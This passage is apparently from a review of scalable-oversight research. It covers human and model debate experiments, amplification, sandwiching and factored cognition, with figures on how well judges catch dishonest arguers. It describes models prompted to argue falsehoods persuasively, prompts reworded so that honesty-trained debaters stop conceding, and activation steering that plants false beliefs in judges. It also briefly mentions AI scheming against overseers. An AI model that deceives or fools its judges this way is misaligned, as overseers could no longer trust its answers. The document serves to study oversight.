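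With the story and quotations alone, these 16 judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When they also had arguments and counter-arguments, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. When the researchers paid more for declining to answer, the judges got 66.7% right and 13.7% wrong without arguments, and 64.7% right and 13.3% wrong with them. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in either case. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this. The researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most counter-arguments responded to their target, though they were grading material from their own experiment.

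### A positive result with skilled debaters

A year later, Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, got the result in debate's favour described earlier. They used the same collection of questions but kept only hard ones that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

Nineteen people took part, all on the university's payroll at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only these quotations from the story. After each round she could ask questions, state how likely she thought each answer was, and then either continue or stop.

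A scoring rule gave judges a reason to be honest about their uncertainty:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continues the debate twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who declares the answers equally likely at the start scores −1. A judge who is confidently wrong scores much lower. Each extra round also lowers the score slightly, so that judges don't just wait for the debaters to quote the whole story.

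| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Only debate between people earned judges a better score than they would have got by rating the answers equally likely at the start. Their performance was also close to the highest possible. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as right.

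The evidence for the 10-point difference between debate and consultancy is fairly weak. The reported p-value is 0.04, or 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges. A rough calculation from the number of sessions gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 21 points. The team also did not run the conditions over the same period. It began collecting data in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, by which time the mix of participants had changed and the judges had more practice.

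The results with GPT-4 are even less certain. The same calculation gives an interval from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. The experiment did not find a benefit from debate between models, but it can't rule out one about as large as the benefit it found with people.

The sessions contain better evidence that GPT-4 argued badly. In its debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was particularly bad at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. For studying what happens when an expert lies well, the students were a better substitute for a future model than the strongest model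 available in 2023.

Michael and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. Accuracy was higher with people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). But neither difference is statistically significant, and two levels of skill are not enough to establish a trend.

### What changed between the experiments

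Michael and colleagues give three main reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their judges could not see the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have learned more that way than from the arguments. Their debates had no fixed length, so a lying debater always had to expect another reply. And their judges could ask questions, which had also got Irving and Askell's debates between computer scientists to work.

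None of these changes needed a better model, and neither did the switch from freelance writers to trained debaters, who met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong. People wrote the arguments in all three experiments, and a university that had the stories and questions could have run the successful version in 2018.

The team made all the changes at once, though, so nobody can tell which mattered. They also changed the comparison, from Parrish and colleagues' question of whether arguments add anything to the quotations that both sides have picked out to whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Both teams' answers can be true, because a debate judge sees evidence chosen by both sides, and that alone could give debate its advantage over consultancy.

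Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates. The problem was which parts they revealed. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. The experiment did not include a condition in which judges saw both debaters' quotations without their arguments. That would have shown how much the arguing contributed, and it would have taken some more of the participants' time but no computing power.

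### How well people stand in for models

The most serious objection to using human debaters is that nobody has optimised them to win. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest, and they warned that honesty might win among ordinary debaters only because they had not yet learned to lie well. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters a leaderboard and feedback, but each participant took part in only about 43 sessions on average, counting all roles, whereas a model in training can have many thousands of attempts. They accept that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters missed a strategy that would have beaten the judges. Honest debaters also failed to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the two dozen or so debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

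People can still find serious flaws in a method if they look for them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued about counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error somewhere in it, and the honest debater, though sure that the conclusion was false, could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it threatens debate between models as much as debate between people. Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant problem in their experiment, but that is only mildly reassuring because their questions were about short stories, and quoting a few passages can usually settle such questions.

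Human debaters also share the judge's limits. At New York University, the same people served as debaters and judges, and the debaters differed in having read the story. This tests whether a judge can supervise someone who knows more, but not someone who reasons far better or who knows things that are hard to put into words. Michael and colleagues mention the intuition that an expert builds up from a very large number of cases. No short quotation can convey that intuition, so a debater who relies on it might lose despite being right.

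Experiments with people are also slow. The 413 sessions took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Each participant could judge only one question about any story, because they would have gone into a second debate knowing what the first had revealed. Carro and colleagues later collected more than 75,000 judgments from models, which is enough to compare many versions of a protocol. With people, every new version takes months of work, so researchers change several things at once and can't separate the effects.

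All of these objections concern the debaters. The judge in the original proposal is a person, and better models don't remove the need to find out how people judge. In the New York sessions, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A third of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after a single round or straight after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would deal with this whoever is arguing. Judges also varied a good deal in accuracy, and the better half were right at least 90% of the time, which gives some support to Irving and Askell's hope of selecting good judges.

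In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and language models judged whether factual claims were true. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for every type of judge, but models assigned human personas were more accurate than the people. A researcher who tested only those models would overestimate how well people judge.

The New York judges may be unrepresentative in the same direction. They were mostly trained debaters, they knew from experience how a dishonest debater behaves, and they almost always started without an opinion about the answer. A member of the public judging a claim about vaccines has none of these advantages. In 2023 the experiment needed people who could debate, and the same people did the judging. By 2026 researchers could recruit 507 people as judges and have models do the debating.

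## Amplification and sandwiching with limited models

A person has more to do in amplification than in judging a debate, because she has to decide how to split up the question and how to combine the partial answers, rather than only choose between answers.

### The loop, step by step

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. For a planner with a model to help her, one round of the loop would go like this:

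1. The planner splits "Which design is better?" into smaller questions, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Separate copies of the model answer these questions.
3. The planner combines the answers and picks a design. This takes value judgments, such as how much extra cost a better night service is worth.
4. The developer trains the model to give her final answer straight away when it receives the original question.
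5. The planner starts again with the improved model, on this question or a harder one.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses M for the model and Amp(M) for a person answering questions with M's help. The amplification loop repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

The model's answers are random at first, so the loop has to begin with questions the planner can answer alone, such as when the last bus leaves the hospital, which she can read in a timetable. Once the model has learned to answer such questions, she can use it to find out which design serves night-shift workers better, and later which design is more useful overall. The process doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say the model still has something to learn from if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

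A weak model disrupts the loop by giving wrong partial answers, which the planner builds into the next round's training. Suppose every question needs five partial answers and one mistake spoils the result. If the model gets 95% of the simplest questions right, the planner's combined answers are right 77% of the time. If the model then learns to reproduce those answers perfectly and she combines five of them, only 28% of her answers at the next level are right. With a model that starts at 99.9%, 98% would be right at that level. Mistakes do less damage on real questions, because some parts matter less and a planner may notice that two answers contradict each other. A weak model may also fail at the training step, if it can't learn to do in one reply what took the planner and several copies of the model many replies.

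### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five mathematical puzzles. One concerns a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards: where does a given card end up after the same shuffle has happened up to 63 times? To answer for 32 shuffles, one can ask where the card is after 16, and then where a card starting from that position is after another 16. If σ stands for one shuffle and x for the card's position, then

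σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

and each half splits again in the same way. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable defined by a long chain of other variables.

A hand-written program did the splitting and combining instead of a person, and a second model learned to imitate that program so that the researchers could run the program less often. The main model's published dimensions imply roughly 30 million parameters. That is tiny by today's standards, and a university could easily have trained a model of that size in 2018.

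For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on the true answers. Amplification also solved all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls per puzzle to the program that served as the expert. If this held for real tasks, experts could teach a model how to break problems down without having to solve them.

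The puzzles are a poor guide to questions in ordinary language. They come with a correct way to split them up, and Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The program could also look up basic facts that were always right, such as where a single shuffle sends a card. In the network puzzle, it rejected the model's answer if the proposed next point had no direct connection to the start. A planner who is told that a bus route would suit pensioners has no comparable facts to look up.

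Some parts of a question may also be as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Splitting a larger question might produce this one, but experts could still disagree about the answer. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

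### People who each saw one step

Researchers can test whether splitting problems works in ordinary language without using a model. Ought, a non-profit, had people play the part of the model's copies. It studied what it called factored cognition, in which a group solves a complex problem while each member sees only a small piece of it.

In an experiment that Ought published in January 2020, people evaluated short arguments for claims about film reviews. One step might be that a certain quotation shows the reviewer liked the acting. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. If the claim was false, at least one step should have looked wrong to whoever saw it.

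The method worked for some arguments, and participants found implausible steps in arguments for false claims. But they also disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Someone who had read the whole review could have settled many doubtful steps from context, which the design deliberately removes. Film reviews are also much easier to judge than anything we would want scalable oversight for.

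Ought later moved to language models and built Elicit, a research assistant. The change made sense because people had only been stand-ins for copies of a model, and they were slow and expensive. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a model could itself answer small questions in ordinary language.

### Cotra's proposal

Sandwiching is one way to make limited models useful for oversight research. Non-experts work with a model, and experts only check the result. The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed studying a scaled-down version of the problem of supervising superhuman systems by working on models that already had the potential to outperform people at a particular task.

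Playing Go is unsuitable for studying oversight, even with a program that beats every person, because the rules determine who has won. A better task would be answering questions about a scientific paper when the model can read all of it and its overseers can read only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper then check the answers in place of experts.

Bowman and colleagues describe a research programme that would repeat such experiments, with researchers revising the method after each check by the experts. The researchers want a method that passes at the first attempt, since there may be no experts capable of checking a future system.

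Critics of the proposal worried that if human feedback determines success, a method could pass by producing work that only looks good. Using experts as judges makes this less likely, but they can be fooled too. Testing on questions with known answers avoids this problem but excludes most of the tasks people care about.

### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

The 2022 experiment took the safer option of using known answers in place of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories also used in the New York University experiments, with a limit of five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story.

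The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation, and it often made mistakes. Participants could question it however they liked, and could reset the conversation to ask again without the earlier answer in the model's context. Five people, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI and paid at least $20 an hour, worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one participant from each group, who had scored over 80% without help.

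| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, an average person with the model beat the best result for the model alone by about 10 points, and closed around 40% of the gap between that result and the experts' accuracy. The vote, which gave confident answers more weight, did even better. The vote's accuracy on MMLU has a margin of error of about 8 points either way because there were only 100 questions, and only four people contributed to each result.

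Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting it between questions, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked them against the story.

Participants still became too confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% when they had the model. The combined vote was at the scale's maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and it was wrong on about a fifth of those. An overseer with no answer key would have accepted those mistakes. Participants even saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not, and could learn which strategies worked. This feedback seems to have taught them little about the subject, as accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second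 halves of the assisted work.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, people were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That would improve accuracy without anyone catching a mistake, and it would stop working once models knew everything their overseers knew. But people probably talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless.

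Recchia and colleagues, who all worked outside frontier laboratories, then ran an experiment in which people had little knowledge to contribute. The 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Seeing arguments for both sides made no significant difference overall, though it helped people when the model was wrong.

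In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to research online and check an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up, and doing the research made them more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Ten people who did the research without seeing any model's answer scored 73%. At the published rates, the first experiment's 192 participants cost about £3,500 and the second's 106 cost about $90,000 before bonuses, so participants can easily cost more than the model.

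### What a university could have done

A university could have run most of the 2022 experiment at the time. The questions were public, the interface was a simple chat window and the participants were affordable. The main obstacle was the assistant, which Anthropic had not released. OpenAI sold access to models that could have handled the exam questions, but they accepted only about 4,000 tokens at once, and the stories average about 5,000. A university would also have needed another way to pick the best of 20 lines of reasoning, since Anthropic used its own model of human preferences.

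Anyone can now download a much stronger assistant, but it is hard to find tasks on which people still improve the result. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a study mostly by university researchers, found that GPT-5-mini answered 80.6% of hard QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 59.2% for Anthropic's model on its own in 2022. A group could recreate the old gap with an older or smaller open-weight model, but the result would then be weaker evidence about strong models.

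Open weights also let non-experts train the model, a part of Cotra's proposal that Bowman and colleagues left out. A university could have people without medical training write and select training examples for a downloaded model, then ask doctors to assess its advice. The doctors' time might well cost more than the computing.

### Splitting work between people and newer models

Xu and colleagues also tested a method close to amplification, with the roles largely reversed. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, almost nine on average, and answered the ones it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined the answers into a final one. On the questions the model had been least confident about, this raised accuracy over people working alone by 25 points on QuALITY and 10 points on factual questions that required searching, but lowered it by almost 42 points on graduate-level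 science questions.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from 122 questions across eight sources. The gain on QuALITY is also hard to attribute to the people, since the model passed them only 0.5% of the parts. Across the full set of questions, combining people and model this way beat the model alone by 0.3 points.

Splitting did not help detect deception, because none of the questions the model produced addressed it. Given a conversation in which an AI system might be behaving suspiciously, the model split up only the subject of the conversation, such as gardening. A person reviewing the parts would have seen sensible questions and answers.

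*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 416 people and 3,957 questions. Its version explained how each part related to the overall goal, and could split unresolved parts again. A vote among three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with help from Google's Gemini. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with its help. The study did not assign people to conditions at random, so the help may not explain all of the change. However, on one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, which left people mostly reviewing its answers.

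In that study, people working without help still correctly answered some questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. These made up 12.7% of all questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or Sonnet had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried to predict when to trust the person, including from the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough for a university to run and modify. None of their methods consistently beat always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

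What a model shows people appears to matter more than how much help it gives them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that people relied too much on a model when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Any university with an API account could test variations on this study.

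Researchers can also divide the work by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer, using experts who can only rule an answer out. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't the heart. If there are K possible answers and each wrong one is equally likely to be ruled out, then

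accuracy of the model = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of cases in which the expert rules out the model's answer)

With four options, if experts rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, the model is correct about 70% of the time. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to any question, and the method works with a model of any strength.

None of these studies runs the whole amplification loop, and researchers have tested it much less than debate. They have run debates with people and with models in both roles, and have trained models to win them. The nearest equivalent for amplification in ordinary language is probably OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books, which Xu and colleagues call an early success. Models summarised short sections and then combined the summaries, with people rating the results. But the models did not learn to summarise a whole book in one step, so they still needed it in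 pieces each time.

The recent studies train no model on the combined answers, so they can't show whether mistakes grow or shrink from one round to the next. Testing this requires repeated training, but not a frontier model. A university could run several rounds on a downloaded model with a few billion parameters, using questions with known answers, and compare each round with direct training on those answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with their puzzles.

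## Debates run through a commercial interface

Amplification needs repeated training, but a researcher can stage a debate with prompts alone. A program sends each debater the question, the answer it must defend and the transcript so far, then shows the exchange to a judge. The debaters can be the strongest commercially available models.

### A hidden story and sixteen drafts

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 argued. Within months, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit with GPT-4-Turbo, using the same collection of stories. Four of the second paper's ten authors were at University College London, four had ties to Anthropic, and the rest came from the company Speechmatics and the research training programme MATS. So the work wasn't entirely independent of frontier labs, but the main debates ran on a model that OpenAI sold to anyone with an account.

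As in the New York debates, only the debaters could read the story, and software marked their genuine quotations. The program picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech using the word probabilities of another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which also had no access to the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

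The 21 human judges were chosen from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained themselves well. They spent over a thousand hours making 6,476 judgments. Their pay would have come to between £10,000 and £20,000 at £10 to £20 an hour, roughly the rate in a later study. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, which is evidence against one explanation for the earlier success with human debaters.

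To compare debaters without using the true answers, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win over the judge with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with a single draft, which gives it an expected win rate of about 69% in their debates. Across 20 debaters, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but with consultants, they were less accurate when the ratings were higher.

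In a further test, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it saw quotations and arguments together. It did worse with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human writers. In 67% of the debates that the human judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen poor quotations. Much of debate's value in this experiment therefore seems to have come from showing the judge the right passages, which makes the result harder to credit to argument.

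### Taking the hidden text away

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three tasks still had a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Those six covered school mathematics, logic, exam subjects, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and image interpretation. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

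On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did better when they could read the text than when they relied on debate. Results were mixed on the five tasks without hidden text or images. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least that large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
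| Gemma 7B, an open-weight model | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Lower |

The two middle rows matter most for oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Their results suggest that debate helps a little at best. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but a judge answering alone would often have beaten consultancy too.

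The team read 24 debates that its best judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. A better debater would not have helped that judge with the puzzles. In the debates about short stories, the honest debater was usually at fault, so a better one might have fixed the problem.

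The whole study took about 5 million calls to models. Even at a fifth of a cent per call, that would be $10,000, a large but possible expense for a university group. The company's own researchers had surprisingly little extra access. They could not see Gemini 1.5 Pro's word probabilities, whereas Khan and colleagues had obtained GPT-4-Turbo's through a competitor's commercial interface.

### Judges who already have an opinion

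A judge's accuracy after a debate depends partly on what she believed before it. Carro and colleagues, led from the Universities of Buenos Aires and Genoa, published an experiment in October 2026 that recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has accepted a shorter version of the paper.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. They divided each into ten subtopics and wrote one true and one false statement about every subtopic. For supersonic aircraft, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and its false counterpart is that the government only funded research and then gave up on the idea. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, giving three speeches of at most 100 words for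 each. The honest debater could point to Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed. They then chose between the two statements about American policy and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they chose again. Each participant judged only one debate, so they could not carry over what they had learned from another debate.

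About half of the judges in each condition were supposed to start with the true general belief and half with the false one. A debate so confusing that every judge ended up guessing would move accuracy towards 50%, so it would appear to help if most judges had started out wrong and to do harm if most had started out right. With a balanced group, the researchers can count how many judges changed their minds for the better and how many for the worse. They got close to this balance by randomly dropping some responses from the larger group, which left 47 and 45 judges for debate but a less even 48 and 32 for consultancy.

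The team recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across conditions. The main comparisons use much smaller groups.

| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
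| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered on another subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

### What the significance tests support

The test behind the first row counts only people who changed their answer. Nineteen moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about three times in a thousand. The researchers ran many tests, and some will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that raised the p-value to .028.

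People seem to have responded to the arguments and not just guessed again. Of the 54 who had been wrong, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of the 38 who had been right. But the group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, and a rough 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from 47% to 68%. The results from these 92 people alone can't show that judges do better than chance after reading a debate.

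The people in the second and third rows read the same kind of debate and answered before any discussion began, so all three groups can be pooled. Together they include 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight of them switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a split that would be very unlikely by chance. The interval for their final accuracy, about 53% to 64%, is entirely above 50%. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger than the headline result suggests, but the gain is probably closer to 10 percentage points than 16.

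People who questioned a consultant changed their minds more often, 34 of 80, but almost equally in both directions. A judge who believed whatever the consultant told her would be right about half the time. The sessions still raised average confidence from 57 to 73. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68, but made people more accurate.

The significant result for debate and the non-significant result for consultancy do not show that debate is better, because neither tests the difference between the two. People's final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a rough interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Their accuracy also improved by about 19 points more with debate, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve.

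Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related subtopics. For example, someone who learns from a debate that Concorde was a working airliner might then judge a claim about its crash in 2000 more accurately. People asked about a related subtopic were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result when the question matched the debate. But the experiment was too small to show whether the benefit carries over. That accuracy isn't significantly better than guessing, and the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points one way to 13 the other. The p-value of 1.0 doesn't show that nothing carried over, because the correction multiplies p-values and caps them at 1. Without the correction, it would be about 0.14.

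The voting result also needs care because the votes were simulated. The researchers took 216 people who had already judged debates, put them in groups of three who had read the same one, and worked out what each group would have decided. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving confident people more weight raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Since the voters came from the first three rows of the table, their result is not independent confirmation that debate works. It does suggest that asking three people is worth the extra money, more so than having them talk, since discussion left accuracy unchanged at about 62% to 63% and made people more confident.

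### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to eight models. Three were open-weight and small enough for a university to run on one graphics card.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
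| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 74.40% | 62.80% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open-weight) | 68.20% | 58.60% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open-weight) | 72.30% | 47.50% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained, and not by a comfortable margin. Each proprietary model judged nearly 200 debates, but these covered only about 100 pairs of statements, with the arguments in two orders. The test for these models treats both orders as separate evidence, which probably makes the result look somewhat firmer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debate was not significant at the usual .05 threshold and could be chance. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041), so debate itself may not have caused the drop.

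The order of the arguments strongly affected the open-weight judges' accuracy. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama was right 74.4% of the time on its own, so debate would seem to help it if experimenters always put the honest side first. Gemma did worse with debate than on its own in either order. Researchers can detect this order effect at little expense by running every debate both ways, and they should do so before drawing conclusions about how persuasive the lies were.

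The proprietary models could already give many of the right answers, probably because the facts were in their training data. To get judges that started out wrong, the researchers prompted the models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement only 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may simply have been following the first instruction, unlike a person who really believes that supersonic aircraft never existed.

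Panels of models were no substitute for panels of people. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy. Making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because judges in the minority adopted the majority's answer, whether or not they had been right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. However, the researchers had also given those judges different personal backgrounds in the prompt, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement.

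### What prompting leaves out

None of the debaters in these three studies was trained on the outcomes of its debates. Both 2024 studies used the usual substitute for training, which is to choose the best of several drafts. This made debaters more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four drafts had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-Turbo on arguments by the human debaters from New York, truncating the stories to fit the model's limit on text length. The fine-tuned model was more persuasive than before but still lost to Claude 2.0.

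Company safety training also interferes with these experiments, because it teaches models to be honest and a debate needs one side to defend a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, so they rewrote their prompts and chose the most tempting wrong answers to reduce this. Carro and colleagues forbade conceding and required every argument to fit the debater's general position, because the two sides might otherwise have ended up saying the same thing in different words. Even a debater that follows these instructions may lie less well than one without honesty training. This would make debate look more effective than it is, because the honest side would win more easily. Outside researchers usually can't test for this because they can't obtain a version of a commercial model from before its honesty training.

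One alternative is to let the model defend the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting from their results the cases in which a model's assigned side matched its own answer. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A lone consultant usually persuaded the judge even when it was wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of these mistakes, though they also rejected more right answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone training a model on the judge's verdicts, because training on accepted mistakes would reinforce them.

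Without the weights, a researcher also has to rely on the model's self-reports. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their confidence, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the panels, the models' confidence after the debate was 10 points higher when their answer agreed with the belief in their prompt, but only 3.5 points higher when it was right. People's confidence was more useful. Among those who read debates alone or before a discussion with other people, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

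Open weights allowed the team to try planting beliefs more directly. They recorded the internal activity of a model while it answered questions as, say, an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, and compared this with its normal activity. The difference gave a direction, v, associated with that character. While the model judged a debate, they then adjusted its activity h at eight consecutive layers:

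new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how strongly the character is present. If it falls below the threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back up to τ, and otherwise nothing changes. The method was weaker than a prompt. When meant to hold false beliefs, the Llama and Qwen judges chose the matching false statement only 34% and 37% of the time, compared with 55% to 80% when the method included a prompt. It also made Gemma worse at questions it could otherwise answer. Access to the weights let the researchers test this method, but it didn't give them a better way to imitate a mistaken person.

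The withdrawal of commercial models is as much a problem with debaters as with judges. Of the five debater models in Khan and colleagues' study, only Mixtral 8x7B had downloadable weights, and Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote every debate in the 2026 study, is closed. After a model is withdrawn, other researchers can still show published transcripts to new judges, human or machine, but they can't find out what the old debaters would have written if the judge had asked a question or the debate had gone on for another round. A group that wants others to be able to test such changes could repeat one condition with open-weight debaters and publish the exact version it used.

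## How the results change with model strength

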